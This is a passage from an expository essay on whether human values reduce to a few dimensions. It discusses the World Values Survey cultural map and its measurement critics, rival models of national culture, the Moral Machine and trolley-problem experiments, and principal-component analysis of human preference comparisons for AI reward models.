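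### Seventy percent of what?

The two axes explain more than 70% of the cross-national variance in the ten chosen indicators. This figure covers differences between national averages, not between individuals, and it leaves out most of the questionnaire, which has well over 200 questions in recent waves.

The share of cross-national variance that the two dimensions explain depends on the choice of indicators. *Exploring the Unknown* (2011) recounts that in 1997 Inglehart analysed more than 20 variables, on subjects from politics to sexual behaviour, and found that two dimensions accounted for "over half" of the variance. With ten indicators, five for each axis, the share is higher, as one would expect after dropping variables. The same two dimensions also appeared in the 1995–1998 surveys, which included 23 countries that the earlier analysis had not covered, so the pattern was not a fluke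 of one dataset.

The restriction to national averages matters even more, because people differ more from others in their own country than countries differ from one another, even on the subjects where countries differ most. In the survey's seventh wave, with 87,882 people in 59 countries, the respondent's country accounted for about 31% of the variance in answers about sexuality, 26% in answers about religion, and an average of less than 10% in answers about the qualities people want children to have. Country did not account for more than half of the variance on any question.

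If the two axes captured 70% of the differences between countries on every subject, they would account for about 22% of the variance between individuals on sexuality (0.7 × 31%), 18% on religion, and less than 7% on children's qualities. Most of the remaining variance is between people in the same country, which the map does not explain.

### How averaging can create a dimension

National averages on two survey items can be perfectly correlated even if individuals' answers are nearly unrelated. Suppose that trust in strangers and approval of divorce are unrelated within every country, so that Swedes who trust strangers are no more or less likely than other Swedes to approve of divorce. Suppose also that differences between national averages account for 10% of the variance of each item, and that a country with a high average on one has an equally high average on the other.

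Across countries, the correlation is 1.0. For individuals from all the countries together, the correlation is a weighted sum of the part between countries and the part within them:

0.10 × 1.0 + 0.90 × 0 = 0.1

If the correlation within countries were −0.1 instead of zero, the overall correlation would be 0.10 − 0.09 = 0.01, and the correlation across countries would still be 1.0. A researcher with only the national averages could not tell whether the correlation within countries was zero or −0.1.

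The same arithmetic changes the number of dimensions. Imagine ten items in two groups of five. Within each country all ten are unrelated. The national averages are perfectly correlated inside each group and uncorrelated between the groups. An analysis of countries then gives two eigenvalues of 5 and eight of zero, so two dimensions explain everything. An analysis of individuals gives correlations of 0.1 inside each group. The two largest eigenvalues are only 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4 each, and the other eight are 0.9. The first two directions carry 28% of the variance, and the effective dimensionality is

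n₂ = 10² / (2 × 1.4² + 8 × 0.9²) = 100 / 10.4 = 9.6

out of a possible 10. Larger differences between countries narrow the gap, but slowly:

| Variance between countries | Two largest directions, across countries | Two largest directions, across people | n₂ across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 28% | 9.6 |
| 20% | 100% | 36% | 8.6 |
| 30% | 100% | 44% | 7.4 |

Real items are somewhat correlated within countries, so the true contrast is less extreme than this. Its size depends on how strongly the items correlate within countries, which political scientists have debated for a decade.

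### Do the answers cohere within countries?

If a value such as self-expression exists in people's minds and shapes their answers, the items that measure it should correlate within each country. Comparing national scores also requires measurement invariance, which researchers test at several levels. The weakest, configural invariance, requires the same items to load on the same factors in every country. Metric invariance also requires the loadings to be equal. Scalar invariance further requires that people who hold a value equally strongly give the same answers on average, wherever they live. Without scalar invariance, a difference between two national averages may reflect how people understood or answered a question.

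Alemán and Woods (2016), in *Value Orientations From the World Values Survey*, found little evidence that either of the original axes exists as a consistent orientation among the public. Welzel's revised pair did somewhat better, but the scores seemed comparable only among a small number of rich, post-industrial democracies. Rudnev (2016), in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?*, reports that he and Hermann Dülmer had earlier tried much the same test, but the answers varied so much between countries that the statistical models never converged.

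The test by Alemán and Woods had gaps of its own. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, points out that they covered only four of Welzel's ten cultural zones, three of them with a single country each, and that they altered the emancipative index. So Sokolov repeated the exercise with all ten zones and the full index. Its twelve items form four groups:

| Component | What the items cover |
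|---|---|
| Autonomy | Wanting children to be independent and imaginative, and not naming obedience |
| Choice | Accepting divorce, abortion and homosexuality |
| Equality | Rejecting male priority in education, jobs and politics |
| Voice | Giving priority to free speech and to people's say in government, at work and in their communities |

In Welzel's analysis, which pooled individuals from 95 countries, almost all the loadings were above 0.7. But pooling mixes the two sources of correlation in the example above, so differences between countries may account for some of the loadings' strength. The index failed even the configural test when Sokolov analysed each zone separately, using the 2010–2014 wave. Every zone had at least one item whose loading was below 0.3, statistically indistinguishable from zero, or negative. A negative loading means that people who give the answer Welzel counts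 as emancipative tend to give less emancipative answers to the other items.

One component did hold up across countries, the three items on divorce, abortion and homosexuality. They had high loadings in every zone, and Sokolov found them comparable across all the countries in the survey using a less strict test that allows small deviations. These items form a real cross-national dimension, but a much narrower one than "self-expression".

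Welzel and Inglehart agreed that the items cohere weakly within countries, which they had reported themselves. But in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence* (2015), they argue that coherence among individuals is the wrong test. Their constructs describe what is common in a society, and a pattern can exist at that level even if it is entirely absent among individuals. They would judge an index mainly by how it relates to other variables, such as how democratic a country is.

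They also offer a reason for the weak correlations within countries. Individual answers contain random error, which cancels out when a thousand of them are averaged, so national averages should show the true relationship more clearly. Random error must be part of the explanation, but it is probably not all of it. If two items correlate at 0.1 within countries and at 0.9 across national averages, random error alone could account for the gap only if each item had a reliability of about 0.11 within countries (0.1 / 0.11 ≈ 0.9). Almost nine-tenths of the variance in people's answers would then be noise, and few survey questions are that unreliable.

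Averaging also doesn't remove errors that are shared across a country. If everybody in a country tends to choose the ends of the scale, or a translation makes one question sound harsher, the national average is biased. Sokolov argues that such measurement errors can account for part of the strong correlations between countries.

Much of the remaining argument is about whether the index is reflective or formative. In a reflective measure, an underlying value causes the answers, so they should rise and fall together. In a formative measure, the researcher defines the index as a combination of parts. The Human Development Index is formative, and it is widely accepted even though its parts could diverge. Welzel and Inglehart say that their indices are formative too. Sokolov thinks emancipative values fit the reflective description better, and Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues argue in *Why Measurement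 Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that a later defence of the formative reading gives too little theoretical argument for it.

Sokolov also objects that a formative index can correlate strongly with outcomes while obscuring which of its components produce the correlation. For example, if an index adds up four unrelated components of equal weight, and only one of them correlates with democracy, at 0.8, the whole index will correlate with democracy at 0.4. That figure alone doesn't show that the other three components contribute nothing to the correlation.

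The formative defence also has a drawback that its supporters rarely mention. If researchers define an axis by adding up parts that need not go together in anyone's mind, the axis can be a useful summary of countries, but it cannot be evidence that human belief systems reduce to it. Welzel and Inglehart therefore seem unable to keep both their map and the literal version of the association's claim.

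The critics' tests are not decisive either. In a country where nearly everyone says that homosexuality is never justifiable, answers vary little, so the item's factor loading may be low even though people understand the question. In *Rethinking Measurement Equivalence in Comparative Political Research*, Zhirkov and Welzel (2024) take up this problem for attitudes to sexual freedom and challenge the assumption that a different factor solution in each country means the questions are not equivalent. A failed invariance test is therefore a warning about comparisons between countries, but does not by itself prove that people's values are organised differently in those countries.

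### Other axes through the same countries

Other researchers have given the two dimensions different names. The most influential earlier model came from the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede, who compared employees' answers across countries and described four dimensions of national culture. One of the four was individualism versus collectivism, or how far people look after themselves rather than rely on and serve a close group. *Are Individual-Level and Country-Level Value Structures Different?* (2010) notes that Hofstede found no dimensions matching these four among individuals. A fifth dimension, long-term orientation, came later.

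Michael Minkov has reduced Hofstede's model to two axes. *A test of Hofstede's model of culture following his own approach* (Minkov and Kaasa, 2021) failed to find two of Hofstede's dimensions, uncertainty avoidance and masculinity against femininity, even with questions about work like his. It did find individualism and a contrast that Minkov calls flexibility against monumentalism. People in monumental cultures tend to describe themselves as proud, consistent and unchanging, while people in flexible cultures tend to describe themselves as more modest and adaptable. *A Reconsideration of Hofstede's Fifth Dimension* (2018) measured this contrast among almost 53,000 people in 54 countries and found that it predicted educational achievement better than any other known dimension of national culture. East Asian countries are near the flexible end, and Latin American and some African countries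 are near the monumental end.

Minkov's map is closely related to Inglehart and Welzel's, although its axes sound little like religion and self-expression. On Inglehart and Welzel's map, most countries lie near a diagonal from the lower left (traditional, survival) to the upper right (secular, self-expressive), which is close to Minkov's individualism axis. The other diagonal resembles his flexibility-monumentalism axis. It runs from East Asia, which is very secular but only moderately self-expressive, to Latin America, which is religious but more self-expressive than its incomes would suggest.

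*Are Different Two-Dimensional Models of Culture Just a Matter of Different Rotations?* (2022) tested this question with data from the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. It reproduced Inglehart's dimensions using items chosen to take account of his critics, then rotated the axes by various angles until they matched other published models. It concludes that no placement of the axes is right or wrong, which undercuts any claim that "secular-rational" or "individualist" names a basic human dimension.

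Schwartz's theory of national cultures fits this picture only in part. It is separate from his value circle for individuals and has seven cultural values, arranged in three oppositions:

| Problem every society faces | One answer | The opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| How individuals relate to groups | Intellectual and affective autonomy | Embeddedness |
| How to get people to behave responsibly | Egalitarianism | Hierarchy |
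| How to treat nature and the social world | Harmony | Mastery |

Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) argue that autonomy against embeddedness, individualism against collectivism, and survival against self-expression all measure the same differences between countries. Turning Inglehart's axes 27 degrees clockwise raises the correlation between autonomy-embeddedness and survival-self-expression to 0.82 across 47 countries. But Schwartz's contrast of hierarchy and mastery with egalitarianism and harmony remains nearly uncorrelated with Inglehart's traditional against secular-rational axis. Similarly, Minkov and Kaasa (2024), in *Aligning Schwartz's model of culture with that of Minkov-Hofstede*, conclude that Inglehart and Welzel's model is a rotated and flipped version of the common map, whereas Schwartz's has no axis that separates East Asia from Latin America and Africa. Rotation can match two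 maps only if they span the same plane, and Schwartz's and Inglehart's share only one dimension.

Schwartz's national scores are also averages, which can hide divisions within a society. If half of a country rates stimulation 6 and conformity 2, and the other half does the reverse, both values average 4, just as they would if everyone rated both at 4. To avoid this problem, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020), in *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, compare each person's ranking of ten values with ten ideal rankings, one for each starting point on Schwartz's circle. They assign the person to a type if the correlation with an ideal ranking is at least 0.5, then compare how common each type is in different countries. Using data from two rounds of the European Social Survey, they recommend two axes for cultures, which they call alteration against preservation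 and amenability against dominance.

### Why two, again?

Many teams have found two dimensions along which cultures differ, and there is decent evidence for both, but there may be more. Fog (2021), in *A Test of the Reproducibility of the Clustering of Cultural Variables*, found that independent sets of cultural variables, taken from many studies, produce the same two factors. The first reflects the combined effects of economic development and modernisation.

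In a larger pool of variables, two factors leave out about half of the variance. In a factor analysis of 87 published cultural variables in 47 countries, the first factor accounts for 34% of the variance, the second for 15%, and the next three for 11%, 6% and 6%. If these shares are treated as shares of the eigenvalues, n₂ is about 6. The scree plot suggests that between three and five factors would be adequate. Researchers usually stop at two because the later factors have been hard to interpret and have not reappeared reliably in other data. These are good reasons for caution, but they are not evidence that the remaining variance has no structure.

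Convenience is also part of the reason for using two dimensions. The 2022 study of rotations starts from the need for a "simple and graspable" model and calls two dimensions a reasonable choice. There is also a case for using only one. Li and Bond reanalysed Inglehart and Baker's data in 2010 and found a single factor more appropriate. Inglehart later reported that one factor accounted for 81% of the cross-national variation in the most important measures.

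### What history puts on the map

The first dimension keeps appearing across analyses, and in the analysis of 87 variables it correlates at 0.74 with the Human Development Index. Prosperity, schooling, life expectancy, democracy, secularisation and tolerance have tended to increase together, and average survey answers have changed with them. This pattern does not establish which came first. These trends may also separate, since democracy has recently lost ground in many places while incomes kept rising.

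Apart from income, religion and political history explain much of a country's position on the map. Historically Protestant countries lie near one another, as do Catholic, Orthodox, Islamic and Confucian ones, even though many of their inhabitants no longer attend services. A study of 495,011 people born between 1900 and 1999 in 110 countries found that younger generations had become more individualistic as economies grew, but that roughly half of the variation in national orientations was specific to each country and reflected older historical differences.

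The same history makes 100 countries weaker evidence than 100 independent cases would be. Denmark, Norway and Sweden share a religious past and have related languages and similar institutions, so they are hardly three independent tests of whether secular countries are also tolerant. If a few historical processes each shaped a whole region, a few dimensions would be enough to describe national averages, even if the values of the people in each region were much more complicated.

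The two sides of the dispute are closer on this point than their exchanges suggest. Minkov and Welzel, with five other researchers, insist that comparing societies' cultures differs from comparing individual minds (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024, *Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology*). Hofstede's tradition compares cultures, so its two axes don't describe what one person cares about.

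Priorities that people share do not show up as dimensions, whether the analysis compares countries or individuals. People nearly everywhere rate family very highly, so it does not define an axis, whereas religion varies a great deal between countries and is the main component of one. A Brazilian parent and a Japanese parent may be far apart on the map and still agree that their children matter most.

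Even on the subjects that do appear, knowing a person's country only modestly improves a guess at their answer. For questions about sexuality, where countries account for 31% of the variance, knowing the exact average for a stranger's country reduces the typical error in guessing the stranger's answer by about 17% (the square root of 0.69 is 0.83). For a question where countries account for 10% of the variance, it reduces the error by about 5%.

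## The Moral Machine and other experiments with moral dilemmas

Experiments with moral dilemmas ask participants to choose between two bad outcomes. A questionnaire, by contrast, lets people rate freedom, family and safety as very important without trading one off against another. Researchers infer from many such choices how much weight people give each consideration. The largest of these experiments is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide what a self-driving car should do when a fatal crash is unavoidable. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

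### Thirteen crashes in a session

In every scenario the car's brakes have failed, and it will kill one of two groups, depending on whether it stays on course or swerves. Both groups may be crossing the road, or one may be sitting in the car. The site draws the characters from a set of 20, which includes a baby in a stroller, an elderly man, a female doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session has 13 scenarios, and in each one the visitor clicks on the outcome they find preferable.

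Twelve of the 13 scenarios test six attributes, with two scenarios for each. In a gender scenario, for example, each woman on one side is matched with a man of the same type on the other, such as a female doctor with a male doctor. The thirteenth scenario is completely random. The site randomises three more attributes: who is in the car, who is crossing legally, and which group will die if the car does nothing. The table lists all nine, from the strongest average preference to the weakest.

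| Attribute | What players favoured on average | How the site varied it |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Humans over pets | Two scenarios a session |
| Number | More lives over fewer | Two scenarios a session |
| Age | The young over the elderly | Two scenarios a session |
| Law | People crossing legally over people crossing illegally | Randomised throughout |
| Social status | Higher status over lower | Two scenarios a session |
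| Fitness | The fit over the less fit | Two scenarios a session |
| Gender | Women over men | Two scenarios a session |
| Relation to the car | Pedestrians over passengers | Randomised throughout |
| Intervention | Staying on course over swerving | Randomised throughout |

According to the supplement to *The Moral Machine experiment*, the first six kinds of scenario allow 1,421,927 pairs of groups. Each pair can occur in 18 combinations of law, position and intervention, which makes about 26 million scenarios. One person could answer only a small fraction of them, so Awad and colleagues needed a way to combine answers from people who had seen different scenarios.

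They used conjoint analysis, a method that market researchers and political scientists use to separate the influence of several features that vary at the same time. Its main result is the average marginal component effect. This is the change in the probability that people spare a group when one attribute changes, averaged over all the combinations of the other attributes. For age, the effect is 0.49. In an age scenario a younger group always faces an older one and players spare exactly one of them, so the two probabilities must add up to 1:

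0.745 (sparing the younger group) − 0.255 (sparing the older group) = 0.49

Players therefore spared the younger group about three times out of four. The figure would be the same if three-quarters of players always spared the young and the rest always spared the old, or if every player spared the young in three out of four crashes. An average effect measures the direction and size of a preference across a sample, but not how much the people in it differ. Factor analysis mainly describes how people's answers vary together, and leaves out the average preference.

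### Why there are nine attributes

The number nine comes from the experimenters, who chose the attributes before anyone played. The site varied the attributes independently, so the analysis was bound to produce nine estimates, one for each. If players had ignored gender completely, it would still have appeared in the results with an effect of zero.

Other researchers have described the same decisions with different numbers of variables. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats them as choices among 20 character types, while *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) assigns 24 weights to each of 137 countries. The attributes in the original study also depend partly on how they were defined. The site's scenarios about social status included criminals, doctors and pregnant women, but Awad and colleagues limited the published analysis to homeless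 people and executives for a cleaner comparison.

Attributes also do not match values one to one. Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025), in *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, point out that people might spare a child because children are less able to jump out of the way, or because everyone deserves a chance to live a certain number of years. The Moral Machine records both motives as a preference for the young, but they would have different effects in other situations, such as a choice between a healthy adult and a frail adult of the same age. One value can also influence preferences on several attributes. Someone who wants to protect the vulnerable may favour children, the elderly and the unfit, but favouring children and favouring the elderly shift the estimate for age in opposite directions.

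To learn how many dimensions people differ on, a researcher would have to estimate the nine weights separately for each person or country and then see which weights rise and fall together. This is hard to do for individuals because thirteen decisions are very few for estimating nine weights, but countries have enough players.

### What players shared and where countries differed

Three preferences were much stronger than most of the others: sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. Players most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They were 15 percentage points more likely to spare a girl than an adult man or woman.

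About 490,000 players also filled in a survey about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any of the nine preferences by as much as 0.1. When Awad and colleagues divided the players into two groups by each characteristic, both groups always leaned the same way. Men and women both favoured sparing women, for instance, but women did so more strongly. This is good evidence that the main preferences are not limited to one social group, but weaker evidence that individuals agree, because two people of the same age, sex and politics can still make opposite choices.

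To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 players, put the nine effects on a common scale, and grouped similar countries with a clustering program. They describe three large clusters:

| Cluster | Countries | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Contains Scandinavian and Commonwealth subgroups |
| Eastern | Many East Asian and Islamic countries | Weaker preference for the young and for high status |
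| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French influence | Stronger preference for women and the fit, weaker preference for humans over pets |

These are differences of degree. Only the moderate preference for sparing people crossing legally and the weak preference for sparing pedestrians were about equally strong in all three clusters.

The clusters resemble regions on Inglehart and Welzel's cultural map. The further a country is from the United States in its answers to the World Values Survey, the further it tends to be in its Moral Machine choices (a correlation of 0.49). Players in individualistic countries more strongly preferred to save the larger group, and players in collectivistic countries had a weaker preference for saving the young. Players were harsher on people who crossed illegally in countries with higher incomes and stronger legal institutions, and favoured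 high-status characters more in countries with more unequal incomes. These correlations make it unlikely that people were clicking at random, but they do not identify a cause, because countries that differ in income also differ in religion, history and much else.

The number of clusters does not establish the number of dimensions. The averages of any three groups lie on a plane, however many attributes researchers measure. Like the motives in the sorting study, the countries also form a tree that researchers could cut at another level, which would make the Scandinavian or Latin American subgroups separate clusters.

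### Compressing the characters into principles

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, tried to describe the choices with abstract principles instead of separate values for every character. They start from 24 inputs, which cover the 20 characters and facts about the situation, such as how many people are crossing on a red light. A fixed table translates these inputs into 18 features. A female doctor, for example, counts towards both "female" and "doctor". Each person has a weight for every feature, and the value of an outcome is the weighted sum of the features of those who survive. If U is the value of swerving minus the value of staying on course, then

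P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U))

A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

The model is hierarchical: it treats each person's weights as scattered around an average for that person's group. When each person has given only a few answers, the model can fill the gaps with what is typical of the group. Kim and colleagues tested it on people drawn from a set of 10,000 players, using each person's first eight decisions to fit the weights and the other five to check the predictions. Accuracy rose as they increased the group from 4 to 128 people. A version that treated each person in isolation did not improve, since it could not use one player's answers to estimate another's weights. Weights for the 18 features also predicted choices better than separate weights for the characters did.

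This supports the idea that people judge the characters by features they have in common. But the 18 features are only modestly fewer than the 24 inputs, and twice as many as the nine attributes. Kim and colleagues also chose the features by hand.

Kim and colleagues' model estimates how the weights correlate across people, which is the information needed to count dimensions. For example, someone who puts a high value on infants probably also puts a high value on pregnant women. Kim and colleagues illustrate this with data from 99 players in Denmark, but they do not count dimensions. The players made only 1,287 decisions, each between two options, which is hardly enough to estimate the 153 correlations among 18 weights.

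### Adding terms until a simple model matches a neural network

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for considerations that a simple model leaves out. They used 15.2 million decisions in which both groups were pedestrians. Their starting model has 22 terms: a value for each of the 20 characters, a penalty for swerving and a penalty for crossing illegally. A group's value is the sum of its members' values and any penalties.

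They also trained a neural network with over 3,000 parameters on the same decisions. It can represent almost any combination of the inputs. It did worse than the additive model with little data but better with millions of decisions, so the additive model was missing something systematic.

Agrawal and colleagues looked for what the additive model was missing by comparing its predictions with the network's, which smooth out flukes in people's choices. In a dataset this large, many of the additive model's biggest errors are due to such flukes. In one dilemma, for example, 99.4% of 649 participants let the car kill four people to spare a dog and three cats, but in 44 very similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The researchers looked for a pattern in the largest disagreements between the additive model and the network, added terms to capture it, and repeated the process four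 times.

| Model | Terms | Accuracy on new dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 2 | 63.0% |
| Values of the 20 characters | 20 | 71.9% |
| Both | 22 | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts between groups | 28 | 76.0% |
| Final model | 211 | 76.8% |
| Neural network | Over 3,000 | 76.8% |

No model could reach 100%, because different people choose differently in the same dilemma. Always predicting the majority's choice would be right 80.4% of the time. This is a slight overestimate, because the same decisions determine the majority and test the prediction. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The first 22 terms therefore achieve 84% of the possible improvement over guessing (25.6 of 30.4 percentage points), and the other 189 raise this to 88%.

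On these figures, a short list of considerations seems nearly enough. But overall accuracy gives little weight to a rule that applies in only a few dilemmas, even if people hold it firmly. The first pattern Agrawal and colleagues found was such a rule. When a human was crossing illegally in the car's path and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane, the additive model's penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the higher value it gave the human. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that 70% of people would kill the human, but only 30% did. People seem to put humans before animals whatever the traffic signals are, and a sum of separate values and penalties can't represent that rule.

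The number of terms also depends on which ones a researcher thinks of. Agrawal and colleagues also tried a standard automatic method. It started with 1,562 terms, most of them combinations of two or three inputs, and discarded those that made no reliable difference. It kept 181 and reached 75.8%. The model with 28 terms did better because its single term "humans against animals" replaces a combination of at least twenty inputs.

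### When one attribute changes the effect of another

Many of the 189 added terms are interactions, which means that the effect of one attribute depends on another. Suppose the choice is between a girl and an old woman. If an adult woman joins each side, an additive model must make the same prediction as before, because her value cancels out:

(girl + woman) − (old woman + woman) = girl − old woman

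The players' choices were close to this when the girl was crossing legally. With the car heading towards her, they spared her side 89% of the time when she was alone and 87% when the women were there. When she was crossing illegally, the figures were 66% and 53%. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse a child for breaking a traffic rule, as criminal law does, but don't excuse a group that includes an adult.

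They published their predictions, then tested this and two other interactions in new experiments with about 2,000 people. The result for children is hard to interpret. Three of the four predicted differences were statistically significant, but in the published table they go in the opposite direction, with children spared more often when an adult was with them. The paper's text describes the original effect, so the table's columns may be swapped.

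The other two interactions replicated clearly. Given a choice between a criminal and a dog, people saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than they saved a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man in the same position. So the preference for humans over animals is weaker when the human is a criminal. The last interaction concerns crossings without a signal, where nobody is clearly breaking the law. If the car was heading towards a man and could hit a woman instead, people saved the man only 14% of the time, well below the midpoint of 25% between the rates when he was crossing legally and when he was crossing illegally. If the car was heading towards the woman, their choices were close to the corresponding midpoint. People apparently gave the benefit of the doubt only to the person they already preferred to save.

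An average marginal component effect averages over all of this, so it can be correct as an average and still be a poor guide to a particular case. The number of possible exceptions also grows much faster than the number of attributes. The neural network's 42 inputs can form more than 11,000 combinations of three. Most of these combinations are probably irrelevant, but a researcher can't tell which ones matter from the number of attributes alone.

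### Would people rather treat everyone equally?

The Moral Machine doesn't let respondents answer that a car should ignore gender or age. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested the effect of adding that option. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how manufacturers should program self-driving cars, with a separate question for each attribute. Half of the participants had to pick a side, for instance killing men to save women or the reverse. Their answers closely matched the Moral Machine's results, and 87.7% chose to save women. The other half could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% of them did so for men and women.

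Bigman and Gray conclude that the forced choice creates the apparent preference for unequal treatment. They argue that if a version made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the results might well reveal a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. In another of their studies, 89.9% of 993 people preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considers age, gender and status.

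In their *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), Awad and colleagues object to the wording of Bigman and Gray's questions. The first two options mentioned killing, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. It could also have been worded as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. But 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender, so the wording can't explain that result.

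Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from 585,531 players who, after their 13 decisions, used nine sliders to show how much each attribute should matter. The midpoint of a slider meant equal treatment. It was the most common answer for gender, fitness, passengers versus pedestrians, and swerving versus staying on course, but not for species, number, age or law. The slider answers clearly conflicted with the decisions only on social status, where players had favoured high-status characters in the scenarios but chose equality on the slider.

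The two teams therefore agree more about gender, fitness and status than their exchange suggests, but they still disagree about age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people to be treated equally, whereas most slider users favoured the young. The sliders may have encouraged this preference, because each started at an estimate based on the player's forced choices. But the same pattern appeared among players who had moved the age slider.

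This dispute affects what the nine numbers mean. A person may think that a car should never consider gender and still save the woman when the two sides are otherwise identical. Conjoint analysis turns that choice into a positive weight for women. But the person wants to restrict what the car may consider, and the only weight on outcomes that can represent that restriction is zero.

### Missing attributes and unusual players

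The experiment also left out considerations that could matter a great deal. All deaths were certain, although a real car would have to act on probabilities. No character was the player's own child or spouse. Bigman and Gray note that race, religion and disability were also omitted.

Gros and colleagues had participants rate moral attributes and also let them suggest new ones. The initial list was based on medical ethics and included physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility and the cost of damage to the car. On a campus, 100 young adults rated how relevant each attribute was in a range of traffic scenarios. Psychological harm, which the Moral Machine doesn't cover, came second in life-and-death situations. Participants explained that the death of a parent, for example, would hurt more people. They were almost evenly split on whether the list was complete, and Gros and colleagues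 added environmental harm and energy efficiency based on their suggestions.

The ratings also changed with the situation. On a scale from 1 to 5, damage to the car scored 2.0 when lives were at stake and 3.8 in ordinary driving. The score for the legality of the car's action rose from 2.4 to 3.1. Weights from fatal crashes may therefore be a poor guide to the much more common decisions in which nobody is likely to die. The sample was small and young, so the exact scores matter less than the shift between the two situations.

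The Moral Machine's players were volunteers who had come across a popular website. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college, and only 27% of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues reweighted the American players to match the census on age, sex, income and education. The effects kept the same direction and order, apart from the weak preference between passengers and pedestrians. Reweighting can't correct for traits that the census doesn't measure, such as an interest in driverless cars. Still, Bigman and Gray got much the same forced-choice results from samples recruited to resemble the American and British populations.

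### Three trolley problems in 42 countries

The Moral Machine website also offered three older dilemmas, in which a runaway railway wagon is about to kill five people. In Switch, a man can divert the wagon to a side track, where it will kill one person. In Loop, the side track leads back to the five, so the wagon stops only because it hits the one person. In Footbridge, the man has to push a large person off a bridge into the wagon's path. The death is a side effect in Switch but the means of saving the five in Loop and Footbridge, and only Footbridge requires physical force.

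*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) found that people in every country were most willing to sacrifice the one person in Switch (81% on average), less willing in Loop (72%) and least willing in Footbridge (51%). Earlier studies had suggested the same order, but most had small samples from few countries. Awad and colleagues think basic mental processes explain the shared order better than cultural norms do. But the sample was again skewed. Of the roughly 20,000 people who described themselves, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college, so an online culture shared by such people could also partly explain the order.

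The share of people who accepted the sacrifice varied considerably between countries. It was higher where relational mobility is high, meaning that people can easily form new relationships and leave old ones. Across 23 countries, the correlation between relational mobility and acceptance was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, and it persisted after the researchers controlled for individualism, income and religiosity. Their explanation is that people who endorse such sacrifices seem less trustworthy to others, which is a greater risk where friends are hard to replace. A few Asian countries account for most of the pattern, so this explanation needs further testing.

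A single dimension, general willingness to sacrifice one person for five, does not quite describe all the differences between countries, because the gap between Loop and Footbridge also varied. Even if it did, people in every country would still be distinguishing between killing as a side effect, killing as a means and killing by force, a distinction that is not among the Moral Machine's nine attributes.

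## What people prefer in AI answers and value statements

Unlike the Moral Machine's scenarios, two written answers from an AI system may differ in ways nobody planned, such as length, tone or politics, so researchers have to work out afterwards which differences affected people's choices. AI developers collect people's choices between answers in bulk to train reward models, which score answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers then train chatbots to produce answers that score well.

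### From pairs of answers to principal directions

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, analyzed 550,000 comparisons, each between a chosen answer and a rejected one. A language model turns each answer, together with its prompt, into a vector of 2,048 or more numbers that encode its content and style. Subtracting the rejected answer's vector from the chosen answer's gives one difference vector per comparison. Principal component analysis then finds the directions along which these differences vary most, called principal directions. Each can serve as a small reward model that scores an answer by its position along that direction.

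Suppose each answer is described by two numbers, its length and its humour. In two comparisons the answers differ only by 2 units of length, and in two others they differ only by 1 unit of humour. The squared differences average (4 + 4 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2 for length and (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5 for humour, so length is the first direction, with 80% of the total. Squaring removes the sign, so the result is the same whether people prefer long answers, prefer short ones or disagree. Their choices affect the directions only through the average difference, which the method subtracts first. The directions therefore mostly describe how the answers differ, and people's preferences are used when a researcher decides how to weight the directions.

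Luo and colleagues tested the first 100 directions on benchmarks with separate categories, such as safety, humour and scientific rigour. Most of the best-performing directions were among the first 40. Scoring answers by the tenth direction identified the funnier one 96% of the time, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward model with a single score. Some of that success may be luck, because they chose the best of 100 directions using the same questions on which they measured its accuracy. Combining more than about 100 directions did not improve accuracy further.

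They then weighted 100 directions using a handful of examples from each category:

| Benchmark and language model | Examples | Single reward | 100 random directions | 100 principal directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour, rigour and three others, smaller model | 5 | 71% | 85% | 90% |
| Humour, rigour and three others, larger model | 5 | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| Chat, safety and reasoning, smaller model | 15 | 73% | 79% | 81% |
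| Chat, safety and reasoning, larger model | 15 | 87% | 87% | 89% |

The principal directions always did best, but with the smaller model, the better of two kinds of random directions achieved most of the gain. A hundred directions are therefore useful for prediction, but that number is not a count of human values. Also, the "new users" in this test were benchmark categories, not people. The training data pooled everyone's comparisons, and a GPT model supplied some of the labels.

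### Differences that people respond to

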